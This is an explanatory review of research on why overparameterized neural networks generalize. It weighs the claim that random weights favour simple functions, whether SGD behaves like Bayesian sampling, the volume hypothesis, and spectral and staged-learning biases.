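# Critiques and limits of the claim that neural networks generalize because random parameters favour simple functions

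## The claim that random networks favour simple functions, and what its mathematics shows

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on a set of labelled examples, and the network generalizes if it also does well on other examples. Modern networks usually have many more weights than training examples. These large networks mostly generalize well in practice, although classical statistical learning theory predicts that models with so much freedom will overfit, matching the quirks of their training examples and failing elsewhere. The statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995 why this doesn't happen, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) still reported no consensus on the answer.

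In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with random ones and trained ordinary networks on it. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, and this took not much longer than fitting the true ones. A network that has memorized random labels does no better than chance on new images. Training can therefore find functions that do not generalize at all, even in networks that generalize when trained on true labels. Zhang and colleagues also showed that networks generalize without the usual precautions against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights.

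Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that networks favour simple functions even before training, because random weights produce them far more often than complex ones. Real-world problems tend to have simple structure, so a training method that fits the data without adding its own bias should find a function that generalizes. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) still describes simple functions as having comparatively large prior mass and complex ones exponentially less.

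### From weights to functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with them. The map is many-to-one, because slightly changing one weight usually changes none of the network's answers. Each function therefore corresponds to a region of weight space, and some regions are much larger than others. Drawing the weights at random, for example from a bell curve centred on zero, gives each function f some probability P(f). These probabilities form the prior over functions, which depends on the architecture and the distribution of the weights but not on any training data.

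Guess-and-check is a slow procedure that repeatedly draws random weights and discards every draw that gets a training label wrong. It samples from the posterior over functions, which is the prior restricted to functions that fit the training data S and rescaled to sum to one. For a function that fits, P(f|S) = P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the chance that a single random draw gets every training label right. Because P(S) is the same for every function that fits, if one of them is a million times more likely than another under the prior, it is also a million times more likely under the posterior.

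Practitioners train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than guess-and-check. SGD adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on small batches of data. The Bayesian-sampler claim is that SGD finds each function about as often as guess-and-check would. This is a separate claim that needs its own evidence, and Valle Pérez and colleagues introduced it as an informal assumption. The related volume hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill far more of the space than those that do not.

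A theorem links the prior to generalization. For guess-and-check on m training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error ε on new examples satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

For a given number of examples and confidence level, the theorem's bound on the error depends only on P(S). With 64 examples, two possible labels and 95% confidence, if all functions were equally likely, a random draw would fit the data with probability 2^−64, and the bound would be about 56%, which is worse than guessing. If the prior favours functions that fit the data, so that P(S) is 2^−20, the bound drops to about 29%. The formula does not include the number of weights, which is why a bias in the prior is a candidate answer to Breiman's question.

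### The Boolean test case

Nobody can list all the functions that a network for reading photographs could compute, let alone estimate the probability of each, so Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a tiny problem instead. Their network took 7 inputs, each 0 or 1, passed them through two layers of 40 ReLU units, and gave a single output of 0 or 1. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its summed input is negative and otherwise passes it on unchanged. Seven binary inputs can be combined in 2^7 = 128 ways, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each combination. There are therefore 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them.

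In one experiment, researchers drew random network weights 10^8 times and counted how often each function appeared. Many functions appeared more than once, although even one repeat would have been nearly impossible if all functions were equally likely. The functions that appeared often were all simple.

The ideal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, but no general method can compute it. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a compression algorithm. They wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string, counted the distinct patterns the algorithm needs to build it, reading forwards and then backwards, and multiplied the average count by log2(128) = 7. A string of all zeros or all ones gets the minimum value, 7. The string depends on the order of the input rows, but they judged the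 effect negligible for ordinary numerical order, and other complexity measures gave similar results.

When they ranked functions by frequency, a function's probability fell roughly as one over its rank. If that curve holds for all 2^128 functions, P(f) varies over some 39 orders of magnitude. Most of this range is extrapolated, because their largest sample, of 10^10 draws, could directly show only about the first ten orders of magnitude. They also trained the network on target functions of different complexity, using a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong. The network generalized well on simple targets and badly on complex ones.

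### Where the bound comes from

The theoretical side of the argument is an inequality:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b), approximately,

where K(f) is the estimated complexity of the function, and a and b are constants that depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f. The inequality did not originate with neural networks. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived it for rules that turn inputs into outputs and meet certain conditions. The rule must be simple to describe and must not be linear. It needs many possible outputs and far more inputs still, and it must not mainly produce outputs that look random but come from a short program. They tested the inequality on the folding of RNA molecules, a model of circadian rhythm and a model of financial trading, among others.

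For any rule with finitely many inputs, a program can apply the rule to every input and count how often each output occurs. It can then use these counts to build a code that gives common outputs short codewords. A standard construction gives an output of probability P a codeword of about −log2(P) bits. The codeword and the program together completely describe the output, so likely outputs have short descriptions. For example, an output with probability 1/1000 has a description about ten bits long, plus the length of the program.

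This means much only if the program is short, which is why the rule itself must be simple. For a network, the rule is "put these weights into this architecture and evaluate it on every input". The length of that recipe grows only slowly with the number of inputs, while a typical function's truth table doubles with each added input. The condition holds in the limit of large systems. It is doubtful at 128 bits, because a program that builds and evaluates a network may well be longer than the truth table it prints. Dingle and colleagues say that the proof covers the limit and that its success in small systems is a conjecture supported by experiment. Using a compression-based estimate in place of true Kolmogorov complexity is also an assumption, and it fails for outputs such as the digits of π, which a short program can print but no ordinary compressor can shrink.

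### A ceiling without a floor

The inequality implies that a likely function must be simple, but it leaves open whether every simple function is likely. Leonid Levin proved both an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each output for universal computers, machines that can run any program, so every simple output of these machines is also probable. Dingle and colleagues note that their version lacks the lower limit.

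In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) sampled perceptrons, the simplest neural networks, which have a single layer of weights. With 7 inputs, they found the expected upper limit on a function's probability, which falls as complexity rises. That limit still allows simple functions to be improbable. For example, "exactly one of the first two inputs is 1" takes one line to state, but its probability is zero because no perceptron can compute it.

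Less extreme cases are common. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* treats an abundance of simple but improbable outputs as one feature that distinguishes this kind of bias from Levin's theorem. In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020) compare two RNA shapes of equal estimated complexity, one about 560 times more likely than the other. The rarer shape is less likely because it needs isolated single bonds, which RNA chemistry makes hard to form. They describe such outputs as patterns the map "is not good at generating".

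The same paper partly addresses this problem by showing that outputs whose probability falls at least Δ bits below the ceiling have a combined probability of at most about 2^(−Δ+1), up to a constant factor. For Δ = 10, that is one in 512. A random draw will therefore usually give a function near the ceiling, and the two-layer Boolean network behaved roughly this way. But the result applies only to random draws, and a rule that someone chooses for a network to learn may be far below the ceiling. P(S) can then be tiny even though the rule is simple, in which case the theorem linking the prior to generalization gives only a weak guarantee.

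### A bound that unbiased maps also obey

A network for which all 2^128 functions were equally likely would have no bias, but it would still satisfy the inequality, because the upper bound falls to about 2^−128 only at the highest complexity. The inequality therefore cannot show that networks are biased. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the arguments "do not prove that maps are biased", only what form a bias will take if there is one. Mingard and colleagues also wrote in 2019 that arguments of this kind "presuppose bias".

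A map from inputs to outputs is not guaranteed to favour simple outputs when the map itself is complicated. Dingle and colleagues built such a map from a 32 × 32 table of random plus and minus ones, followed by a threshold step much like the one in a simple network. Some outputs were far more likely than others, but the likely ones were no simpler than the rest.

A bias therefore has to be shown another way, either by sampling, as in the Boolean experiment, or by a direct proof. The 2019 paper proves it for a perceptron without a threshold term (the constant that shifts the point at which the unit switches on). Let t be the number of input rows for which the perceptron outputs 1. For n inputs, and weights whose distribution is symmetric about zero, every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^−n. The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and then their signs. All 2^n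 patterns of signs are equally likely, and Mingard and colleagues show that, whatever the sizes, each pattern gives a different t.

The bias arises because each value of t has the same total probability, which is 1/128 for 7 inputs, but some values have many more functions than others. Only the function that always outputs 0 has t = 0, so it gets the full 1/128. Seven functions that a perceptron can compute have t = 1, and they share 1/128 between them. Values of t near 64 have far more functions, so each of those functions has a low probability on average. Random parameters therefore favour functions that nearly always give the same output. The paper also proves that adding ReLU layers strengthens this bias in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

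This establishes a bias towards lopsidedness, which is only a rough stand-in for simplicity. Lopsided functions have short logical formulas, but the alternating string 010101… is also very simple and is perfectly balanced. Among functions with equal t, samples often showed a further bias towards low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The paper does not prove this second bias, and its strength varied with the shape of the weight distribution.

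### Complex functions are far more numerous

Even if any given simple function is more likely than any given complex one, that doesn't mean a random network will probably compute a simple function. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so complex functions can be likely as a group even when each one is unlikely. Dingle and colleagues mention this in a sentence. A forum post, *a brief note on simplicity bias*, makes it the main point, calling the claim about individual functions "pointwise" and warning readers not to mistake it for a claim about what a typical random network computes.

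An example shows how far apart the two can be. The relative probabilities below compare complexity 20 with complexity 100, assuming P(f) falls as 2^(−K/2).

| | K = 20 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 2^20 | 2^100 |
| One function, if P(f) falls as 2^(−K/2) | 2^−10 | 2^−50 |
| The whole class | 2^10 | 2^50 |
| One function, if P(f) falls as 2^(−K) | 2^−20 | 2^−100 |
| The whole class | 1 | 1 |

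With the weaker bias, a single function of complexity 20 is 2^40 times, or about a trillion times, as likely as a single function of complexity 100. But all the functions of complexity 100 together are 2^40 times as likely as all those of complexity 20, because there are so many more of them. The bias towards simple functions cancels out the greater number of complex ones only when P(f) falls as fast as 2^(−K).

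The difference matters for learning, because even an enormous bias towards simple functions can be too weak to make a network generalize. Suppose the target has complexity 20, the training set is 64 of the 128 rows, and very complex functions match the 64 labels only by chance, with probability 2^−64. Under the weaker bias, the functions of complexity 128 start with a combined weight of 2^64. The data reduce this to 1, but the target weighs only 2^−10, so guess-and-check would return one of these complex functions about a thousand times for each time it returned the target. Under the stronger bias, the same class ends with a weight of 2^−64 and the target has a weight of 2^−20, so the target outweighs the class by a factor of 2^44.

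### What happens when the bias changes

Mingard and colleagues took up this problem in 2025 by measuring the distribution over complexity directly. They also conceded that earlier work, including their own, could not show that the bias, rather than some other property of networks, was responsible for good generalization, because nobody had been able to change the bias much.

They changed it by adjusting the weight scale, the spread of the bell curve from which the random weights are drawn, in a network that used tanh instead of ReLU. Tanh is an S-shaped activation function that flattens out for large inputs. The network had 10 layers of 40 units each and, again, 7 binary inputs. When the weight scale is large, deep tanh networks enter what physicists call a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs produce unrelated outputs.

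At weight scale 1, the distribution over complexity in 10^8 random draws was nearly flat, as expected if P(f) falls about as fast as 2^(−K). At scale 8, it was weighted heavily towards complex functions. Each of the simplest functions was still about 10^25 times likelier than the average function, by the authors' estimate, but this bias was too weak to offset the much larger number of complex functions among the 2^128 possible.

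Both networks were then trained on 64 of the 128 rows, from 1,000 random starting points for each target, and tested on the other 64. On simple targets, the scale-8 network made significantly more errors. It tended to learn functions more complex than the target, whereas the scale-1 network tended to learn functions simpler than the target. The difference in errors shrank as the targets grew more complex, and both networks did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among all 2^64 functions fitting the training rows did no better than chance.

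This is much better evidence about cause than a correlation between simplicity and generalization. Only the weight scale changed, while the architecture, data and training method stayed the same, and generalization changed in the direction the account predicts. But the weight scale also sets where training starts, and a bad start could hurt accuracy for reasons unrelated to the prior. There is evidence against this explanation. Mingard and colleagues combined the prior with a term computed from the data alone to predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be, and the predictions tracked the results at both scales. The experiment is also limited because they could weaken the bias but could not strengthen it much.

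A flat distribution over complexity means that a random network is about as likely to compute a complex function as a simple one. The popular claim that "most settings of the weights compute simple functions" is therefore too strong, even for the well-behaved network. The flat prior still gives simple functions a large enough share of the probability for the training data to pick them out.

The bias also depends on the activation function and, for tanh networks, on the weight scale, which makes hardly any difference with ReLU. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of the same study, showed that for infinitely wide tanh networks the prior becomes exactly uniform as depth and weight scale grow without limit. Every function is then equally likely, which the inequality allows. Practitioners do not normally use such settings,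 so this is no objection to the account as applied to ordinary networks, but it does mean that the bias has to be measured for each kind of network.

### Generalizing at all, and generalizing better

Mingard and colleagues claim to answer only a first-order question: why models with so much capacity generalize at all, when nearly all the functions that fit the training data are useless on new data. They distinguish this from the second-order question of why, among models that already generalize reasonably well, one does better than another. The second question includes the effects of architecture, batch size and data augmentation. Valle Pérez and colleagues had made much the same distinction in 2018, when they said that most such tricks change accuracy by a few percentage points and that their approach could not yet explain this effect.

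The distinction between the first-order question and the second determines which criticisms count. The first-order answer still holds if SGD beats guess-and-check by three points on some image task, but it would fail for a task where SGD generalized well and guess-and-check found functions no better than chance. The two questions are not always easy to separate, though. Practitioners tune weight scale for small gains, yet in the Boolean experiments it largely determined whether a network could generalize on simple targets at all. The 2025 paper also leaves a good deal to the second question. Mingard and colleagues accept that SGD probably lets networks learn useful internal features of the data, and that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 likely comes from biases that the training method adds to those present at initialization.

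## Does gradient descent behave like random sampling?

The theorem linking the prior to generalization covers only guess-and-check, so extending it to ordinary training requires the Bayesian-sampler claim. A looser match between SGD and guess-and-check might still explain why networks generalize at all, but SGD would then have its own bias, and the size of that bias would matter.

### Comparing the two distributions

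Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained the same network many times to see how often SGD finds each function. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. They trained it a million times on 10,000 images, each time starting from a random point and stopping as soon as it classified every one correctly, and then recorded its answers on 100 test images. Other experiments used 10^4 to 10^6 trained networks to sort pictures of clothing, film reviews or measurements of the ionosphere into two classes.

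In these experiments, a function is the string of labels that a network gives to the test images. With 100 images, there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible strings. The share of training runs that end in a given string is an estimate of how likely SGD is to find that function.

Drawing random weights until a network fit 10,000 training images would never finish, so researchers estimated the posterior from a Gaussian process instead. As the layers of a random network become infinitely wide, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, with correlations that depend on the architecture. Researchers can therefore use a formula to account for the training labels and then sample test labels directly, without drawing any weights.

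For the most frequent functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average probability of a function that fits the training data is about 10^−30. Both methods found the same 913 functions, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process samples. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement informally. If a function fills a large region of weight space, SGD will probably also reach it from a large set of starting points. When the regions differ in size by many orders of magnitude, the details of SGD's path should make little difference. If so, the agreement should weaken when the posterior favours a few functions less strongly, as it did when they randomized 20% of the training labels. The trained networks then misclassified 13.4% of test images, against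 5.8% for the Gaussian process, and about three-quarters of the training runs ended in functions that never appeared among the Gaussian-process samples. On clean labels, the agreement became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

They also concede "second order" differences that depend on how the network is trained. With Adam, a variant of SGD, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 images raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, which is a small change in percentage points but more than doubles the error. Making the training steps four times larger lowered it to 2.14%. The posterior is the same for all these settings, so it cannot explain the differences.

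### Infinite width and coarse functions

Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the Gaussian process requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers to stay close to that limit, and earlier work had found that the Gaussian process approximates the prior of finite networks well. But Mingard and colleagues compared finite trained networks with an infinite random one, and this gives only indirect evidence about guess-and-check in the finite network. They also acknowledge that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found "more significant differences" when they used repeated random sampling (Monte Carlo methods) to approximate the posterior of finite-width networks.

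Gradient descent and random sampling differ somewhat even at infinite width. The neural tangent kernel describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. In the MNIST experiment, ten million samples from the kernel missed functions that made up 22.5% of the Gaussian-process samples. The average errors were still almost equal, at 1.69% and 1.61%, so two methods can have similar accuracy without finding the same functions equally often.

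The definition of a function is also coarse, because two networks that agree on the 100 test images count as the same function however much they differ elsewhere. A typical network gets only about two of the 100 wrong, so its function is in effect a short list of the images it misclassifies. Mingard and colleagues found that some images are much harder than others and that errors on different images are nearly independent. SGD and the Gaussian process could therefore agree mainly because they tend to misclassify the same images. A larger test set would be a stricter test, but doubling its size roughly squares the number of networks to train.

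### Running guess-and-check itself

Researchers can avoid the Gaussian process by running guess-and-check on a finite network, but only with a tiny training set, because an unbiased guesser needs about 2^n draws to fit n images in two classes. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported that guess-and-check had test accuracy comparable to SGD on small training sets, as did a search method that uses no gradients. They concluded that the bias of gradient descent is not needed to explain generalization. Their work made the volume hypothesis a subject of direct experiment.

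Peleg and Hein traced the match between SGD and guess-and-check to a poor choice of starting weights for SGD. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The range doesn't affect guess-and-check in their ReLU networks, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted class. But it does affect SGD. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is already close to zero once the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradients become tiny, and SGD almost stops while some training images are still close to the boundary between the classes.

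To test this, Peleg and Hein used each method to collect 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small image-recognition network, that fit 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original range of weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With Kaiming initialization, a standard method that adjusts the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check barely changed.

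They also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already classified all 16 training images correctly, yet further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. SGD therefore moves away from typical networks that fit the training data, towards ones that generalize better and occupy less of weight space.

This is strong evidence against the Bayesian-sampler claim for very small training sets. The volume hypothesis is harder to judge, because 82.8% accuracy is well above the 50% expected by chance, and the hypothesis doesn't specify what accuracy counts as generalizing well. Random sampling explains why these networks generalize at all, but a further 13.5 points is a large effect to attribute to second-order corrections.

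Peleg and Hein then changed the size of the networks, using LeNet and two other architectures on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Wider layers improved SGD in every case but made little difference to guess-and-check. The chance that a random draw fits the training data, P(S), also stayed about the same. The error bound for guess-and-check depends on the network only through P(S), so it gives no reason to expect wider networks to do better. The gain from width must therefore come largely from SGD.

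Adding layers made guess-and-check generalize worse, while SGD either got worse or stayed the same. Because both methods showed a similar trend, the researchers attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks can generalize well with enough data. Nobody can test whether guess-and-check would also improve with more data, because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of training examples.

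### Measuring volumes without guessing

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, found the opposite using a method from molecular physics. They treated the weights as the positions of atoms and the training loss as the system's energy. Their simulation moves through weight space and penalizes combinations of training loss and test accuracy that it has already visited often. Once it visits all combinations about equally, the accumulated penalties show how much volume each one fills. This method can measure regions that random guessing would almost never hit.

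They applied the method to points on two spirals, house prices, handwritten digits and polymer properties. At low training loss, the networks that filled the most volume did better than those trained with SGD, or about as well. The advantage was larger in narrow networks. On a regression version of the spiral task, it shrank as the hidden layers widened from 30 units and disappeared at 1,000.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko propose that the disagreement comes from the size of the training set, because Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images. They applied a related physics method to image networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. For training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes, they estimated how many of the weight settings that fit every training image reach each level of test accuracy. They took the most common accuracy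 as the one random sampling would give.

The table shows how many percentage points gradient descent was ahead of random sampling. Full-batch training uses all the training images at every step, whereas SGD uses small batches.

| Data and network | Full batch, 30 images | 300 | 600 | SGD, 30 images | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
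| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

SGD's lead is much smaller at 300 images than at 30 in every row. This fits the earlier finding that SGD and the Gaussian process agree more closely as the training set grows. The trend is less steady from 300 to 600 images, where the lead grew slightly for two of the three networks on Fashion-MNIST and for the deeper network on MNIST. At 600 images, SGD was still ahead by at least five points in every row.

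Whether the gap between the methods narrows with more data also depends on how it is measured. All the methods make fewer errors with more data, which leaves less room for a gap in percentage points. The ratio of errors can still grow. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the same ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

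Dataset size doesn't explain all of Yang and colleagues' results either. Random sampling beat SGD in their MNIST test, which had only 250 training images, and in a spiral test with 40 data points. With 300 MNIST images, Pakman and colleagues found gradient descent ahead by 6.5 to 16.6 points. One obvious difference is network size. Yang and colleagues' MNIST network had only 362 weights, and they found that the advantage of random sampling shrinks with width. But width had no consistent effect on the gaps in the table, so network size is not a complete explanation either.

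The experiments also differ in what counts as fitting the data. Guess-and-check accepts any network that makes no training errors, even if some images are barely on the right side of the boundary. Yang and colleagues kept the weights within fixed limits and looked at networks with low training loss. With the weights limited, a network can reach a low loss only by separating the classes more clearly. In their spiral task, the accuracy of typical networks rose steeply as the loss fell from about 0.6 to 0.05. This difference could explain part of the disagreement, but Pakman and colleagues did not test it because they selected networks by training accuracy alone.

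They acknowledge that networks with binary weights differ from ordinary ones, and they used a version of gradient descent adapted to such weights. Their results support the view that SGD plays a smaller role as the amount of data increases, but do not show that its advantage disappears.

### What mathematicians have proved

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorization, a simplified model that represents one matrix as a product of several others. Depth is the number of matrices in the product, and width is the size of their shared dimensions. Their analysis covers models that only multiply the matrices (linear activation) and models that apply a further function between multiplications (non-linear activation). They prove that guess-and-check generalizes worse as width grows, in a setting where gradient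 descent does provably better. They also prove that guess-and-check generalizes better as depth grows.

The linear case shows why this can happen. Each entry of a product of two random matrices is a sum of many random terms. As width grows, the entries become nearly independent, so the known entries are little help in predicting the rest. But when many random matrices of fixed width are multiplied, one direction comes to dominate, and the product is close to a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Deep factorizations therefore favour simple matrices, which helps when the target is simple too.

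The result about width does not transfer directly to image networks. Even an infinitely wide random network tends to give similar photographs similar outputs, so the training labels remain informative. This may be why Peleg and Hein found that guess-and-check performed about equally well as width increased, instead of getting worse. They also found that it performed worse in deeper networks, the reverse of the result for matrices.

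Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more favourable result for ReLU networks. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can closely approximate the target function. Draw a larger network, of width W and depth D, uniformly at random from all those that fit n training examples to within a set tolerance, with every weight between −M and M. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which its output misses the target by more than that tolerance is at most of order

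wdWD / n,

leaving out logarithmic factors and the dimensions of the input and output.

The proof compares the volume of large networks that copy the small network with the volume of bad networks that still fit the data. To copy the small network, the large one uses some of its units, with weights that can vary slightly, and keeps the rest switched off. Weights leading out of a switched-off unit have no effect, so they can take any allowed value. Only about wWD of the roughly W²D weights need restricted values, which gives a lower limit on the volume of networks that fit the data. A network that is wrong on a fraction t of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − t)^n, which is less than e^(−tn). With enough examples, the volume of bad networks that still fit therefore becomes much smaller than the volume of good ones. The factor d appears because small changes to the weights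 can have larger effects in a deeper network.

For example, suppose the small network has width 10 and depth 2, and the large one has width 1,000 and depth 10. The large network has about ten million weights, but wdWD is only 200,000. The theorem therefore requires far fewer examples than the large network has weights, though still many. Buzaglo and colleagues proved a similar result in 2024 for weights restricted to a discrete set of values. Madhow and Wang extend it to continuous weights and to data with some corrupted labels.

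The theorem supports the volume hypothesis when a small network can explain the data, but it does not show that random sampling matches SGD. It gives an upper limit on the error of randomly sampled networks that fit the data. It does not analyze SGD, which could do much better under the same conditions. The limit also rises in proportion to W, although in Peleg and Hein's experiments greater width hardly changed the accuracy of guess-and-check and improved that of SGD. Madhow and Wang call random selection an unrealistic learning rule and study it to isolate the part of generalization that does not depend on the optimizer.

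## What networks learn first and which features they rely on

Peleg and Hein's results imply that SGD adds a bias of its own, at least on very small training sets, but comparing finished networks does not show what that bias is. Other researchers have tracked which parts of a function networks learn first, or have checked which features trained networks use when several would do. They find that training has a simplicity bias, in that networks learn simple patterns first and sometimes rely only on them. However, the studies define "simple" differently, and none uses the Lempel-Ziv complexity that Valle Pérez and colleagues measured in random networks.

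### Slow waves before fast ones

Fourier analysis breaks a function into sine waves of different frequencies. Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn the low-frequency waves, which vary slowly, before the high-frequency ones, which vary rapidly. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10 and so on up to 50, from 200 evenly spaced points. The network learned the lowest frequencies first and the highest last. The order was the same in a second run, where the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest, even though learning the high frequencies first would have reduced the error sooner.

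They give two reasons for this. First, a network needs large weights before its output can change steeply, as a strong high-frequency wave does, and gradient descent enlarges the weights only gradually. The measured weights did grow as the network fitted higher frequencies. Second, a small change in the weights affects high frequencies less than low ones. By their estimate, the effect at frequency k shrinks at least as fast as 1/k, so the error at frequency 50 would fall roughly a tenth as fast as the error at frequency 5.

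This order matters when the labels contain noise. When Rahaman and colleagues added a rapidly varying disturbance to the labels of MNIST digits, the network learned the true labels first, and its best error on held-out digits hardly changed. A slowly varying disturbance did more damage because the network learned it early too. But even with the rapidly varying disturbance, the held-out error rose again as training continued and the network fitted the noise. Learning simple patterns first therefore can't by itself explain why networks generalize after fitting every training label.

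The shape of the data can weaken spectral bias. In another experiment, the inputs lay on a flower-shaped curve in the plane, and the target varied along the curve. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned high frequencies. A curve with many petals goes in and out repeatedly, so a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along the curve. Whether a pattern counts as simple therefore depends on how the inputs are laid out.

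Image networks that learn lower-frequency functions do not reliably generalize better either. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found spectral bias in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on the much larger ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, changes to training that improved test accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall, but lower frequencies near the examples of each class.

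### A linear classifier that survives

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues studied what networks learn first and whether they keep it. As their standard of simplicity they used a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. They asked how much of a network's success it could explain at each stage of training.

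Two classifiers with the same accuracy may be right about different examples, so accuracy alone can't answer this. Let Y be the true label, F the network's prediction and L the linear classifier's prediction. The mutual information I(F;Y) is the number of bits that F provides about Y, and I(F;Y|L) is the number of bits that F adds for someone who already knows L. The part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains is

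μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L).

If F is a copy of L with some random errors, F adds no information about Y beyond what L provides, and μ equals I(F;Y). The measure needs a baseline because any two accurate classifiers overlap. For example, if two classifiers are each right 90% of the time on balanced classes and their errors are independent, each provides 0.53 bits about Y, and μ is 0.32 bits, or 60% of that.

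Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and an artificial task, using plain SGD with small steps. Until a network became as accurate as a linear classifier, that classifier explained nearly all of the network's performance. In a task that split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, the linear classifier explained 80% of the performance at the end of this phase, compared with 31% for a random classifier of equal accuracy. The 80% may be somewhat too high, because many linear classifiers do equally well on this task and the researchers picked the one that best matched the network. They did not need to do this for the other tasks.

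After this phase, μ levelled off and stayed there even when the network went on to fit every training label. The network added more complex corrections without losing the part that a linear classifier could explain. This retention helps to explain generalization in a way that spectral bias alone does not, because if the early solution works on new data, later memorization does little harm to it.

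The pattern seems to extend beyond linear classifiers, though less cleanly. Networks of two, four and six layers each explained the performance of an 18-layer image network up to some point in training. The six-layer network explained 72% of that performance, compared with 40% for a random classifier of equal accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues say the number of layers may be a poor measure of simplicity and leave open which measure is right.

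### Why learning can happen in stages

Mathematicians can explain staged learning most fully in a two-layer network without activation functions, which simply multiplies two matrices. The target matrix is a sum of components with different strengths. Take one component of strength s, and let u and v be the weights that the two layers give it. The network has learned the component when uv = s. Under gradient descent with very small steps, u grows at a rate of v(s − uv) and v at a rate of u(s − uv). If both start at the same small value, their product a = uv follows

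da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Growth is very slow at first because a is close to zero, then it speeds up, and it stops when a reaches s. The time a component takes to appear is proportional to 1/s, apart from a logarithmic factor, so a component four times as strong appears in about a quarter of the time. The error therefore falls in steps, with long plateaus between them. On each plateau, the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero but the error can still fall in some direction. Each step adds a component, so "simple" here means having few components.

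This order depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, an idealized version of the optimizer Muon. In the same two-layer model, spectral gradient descent avoids the saddle points and does not learn the components gradually. The network and its parameter-function map are identical in both cases, so the difference comes from training.

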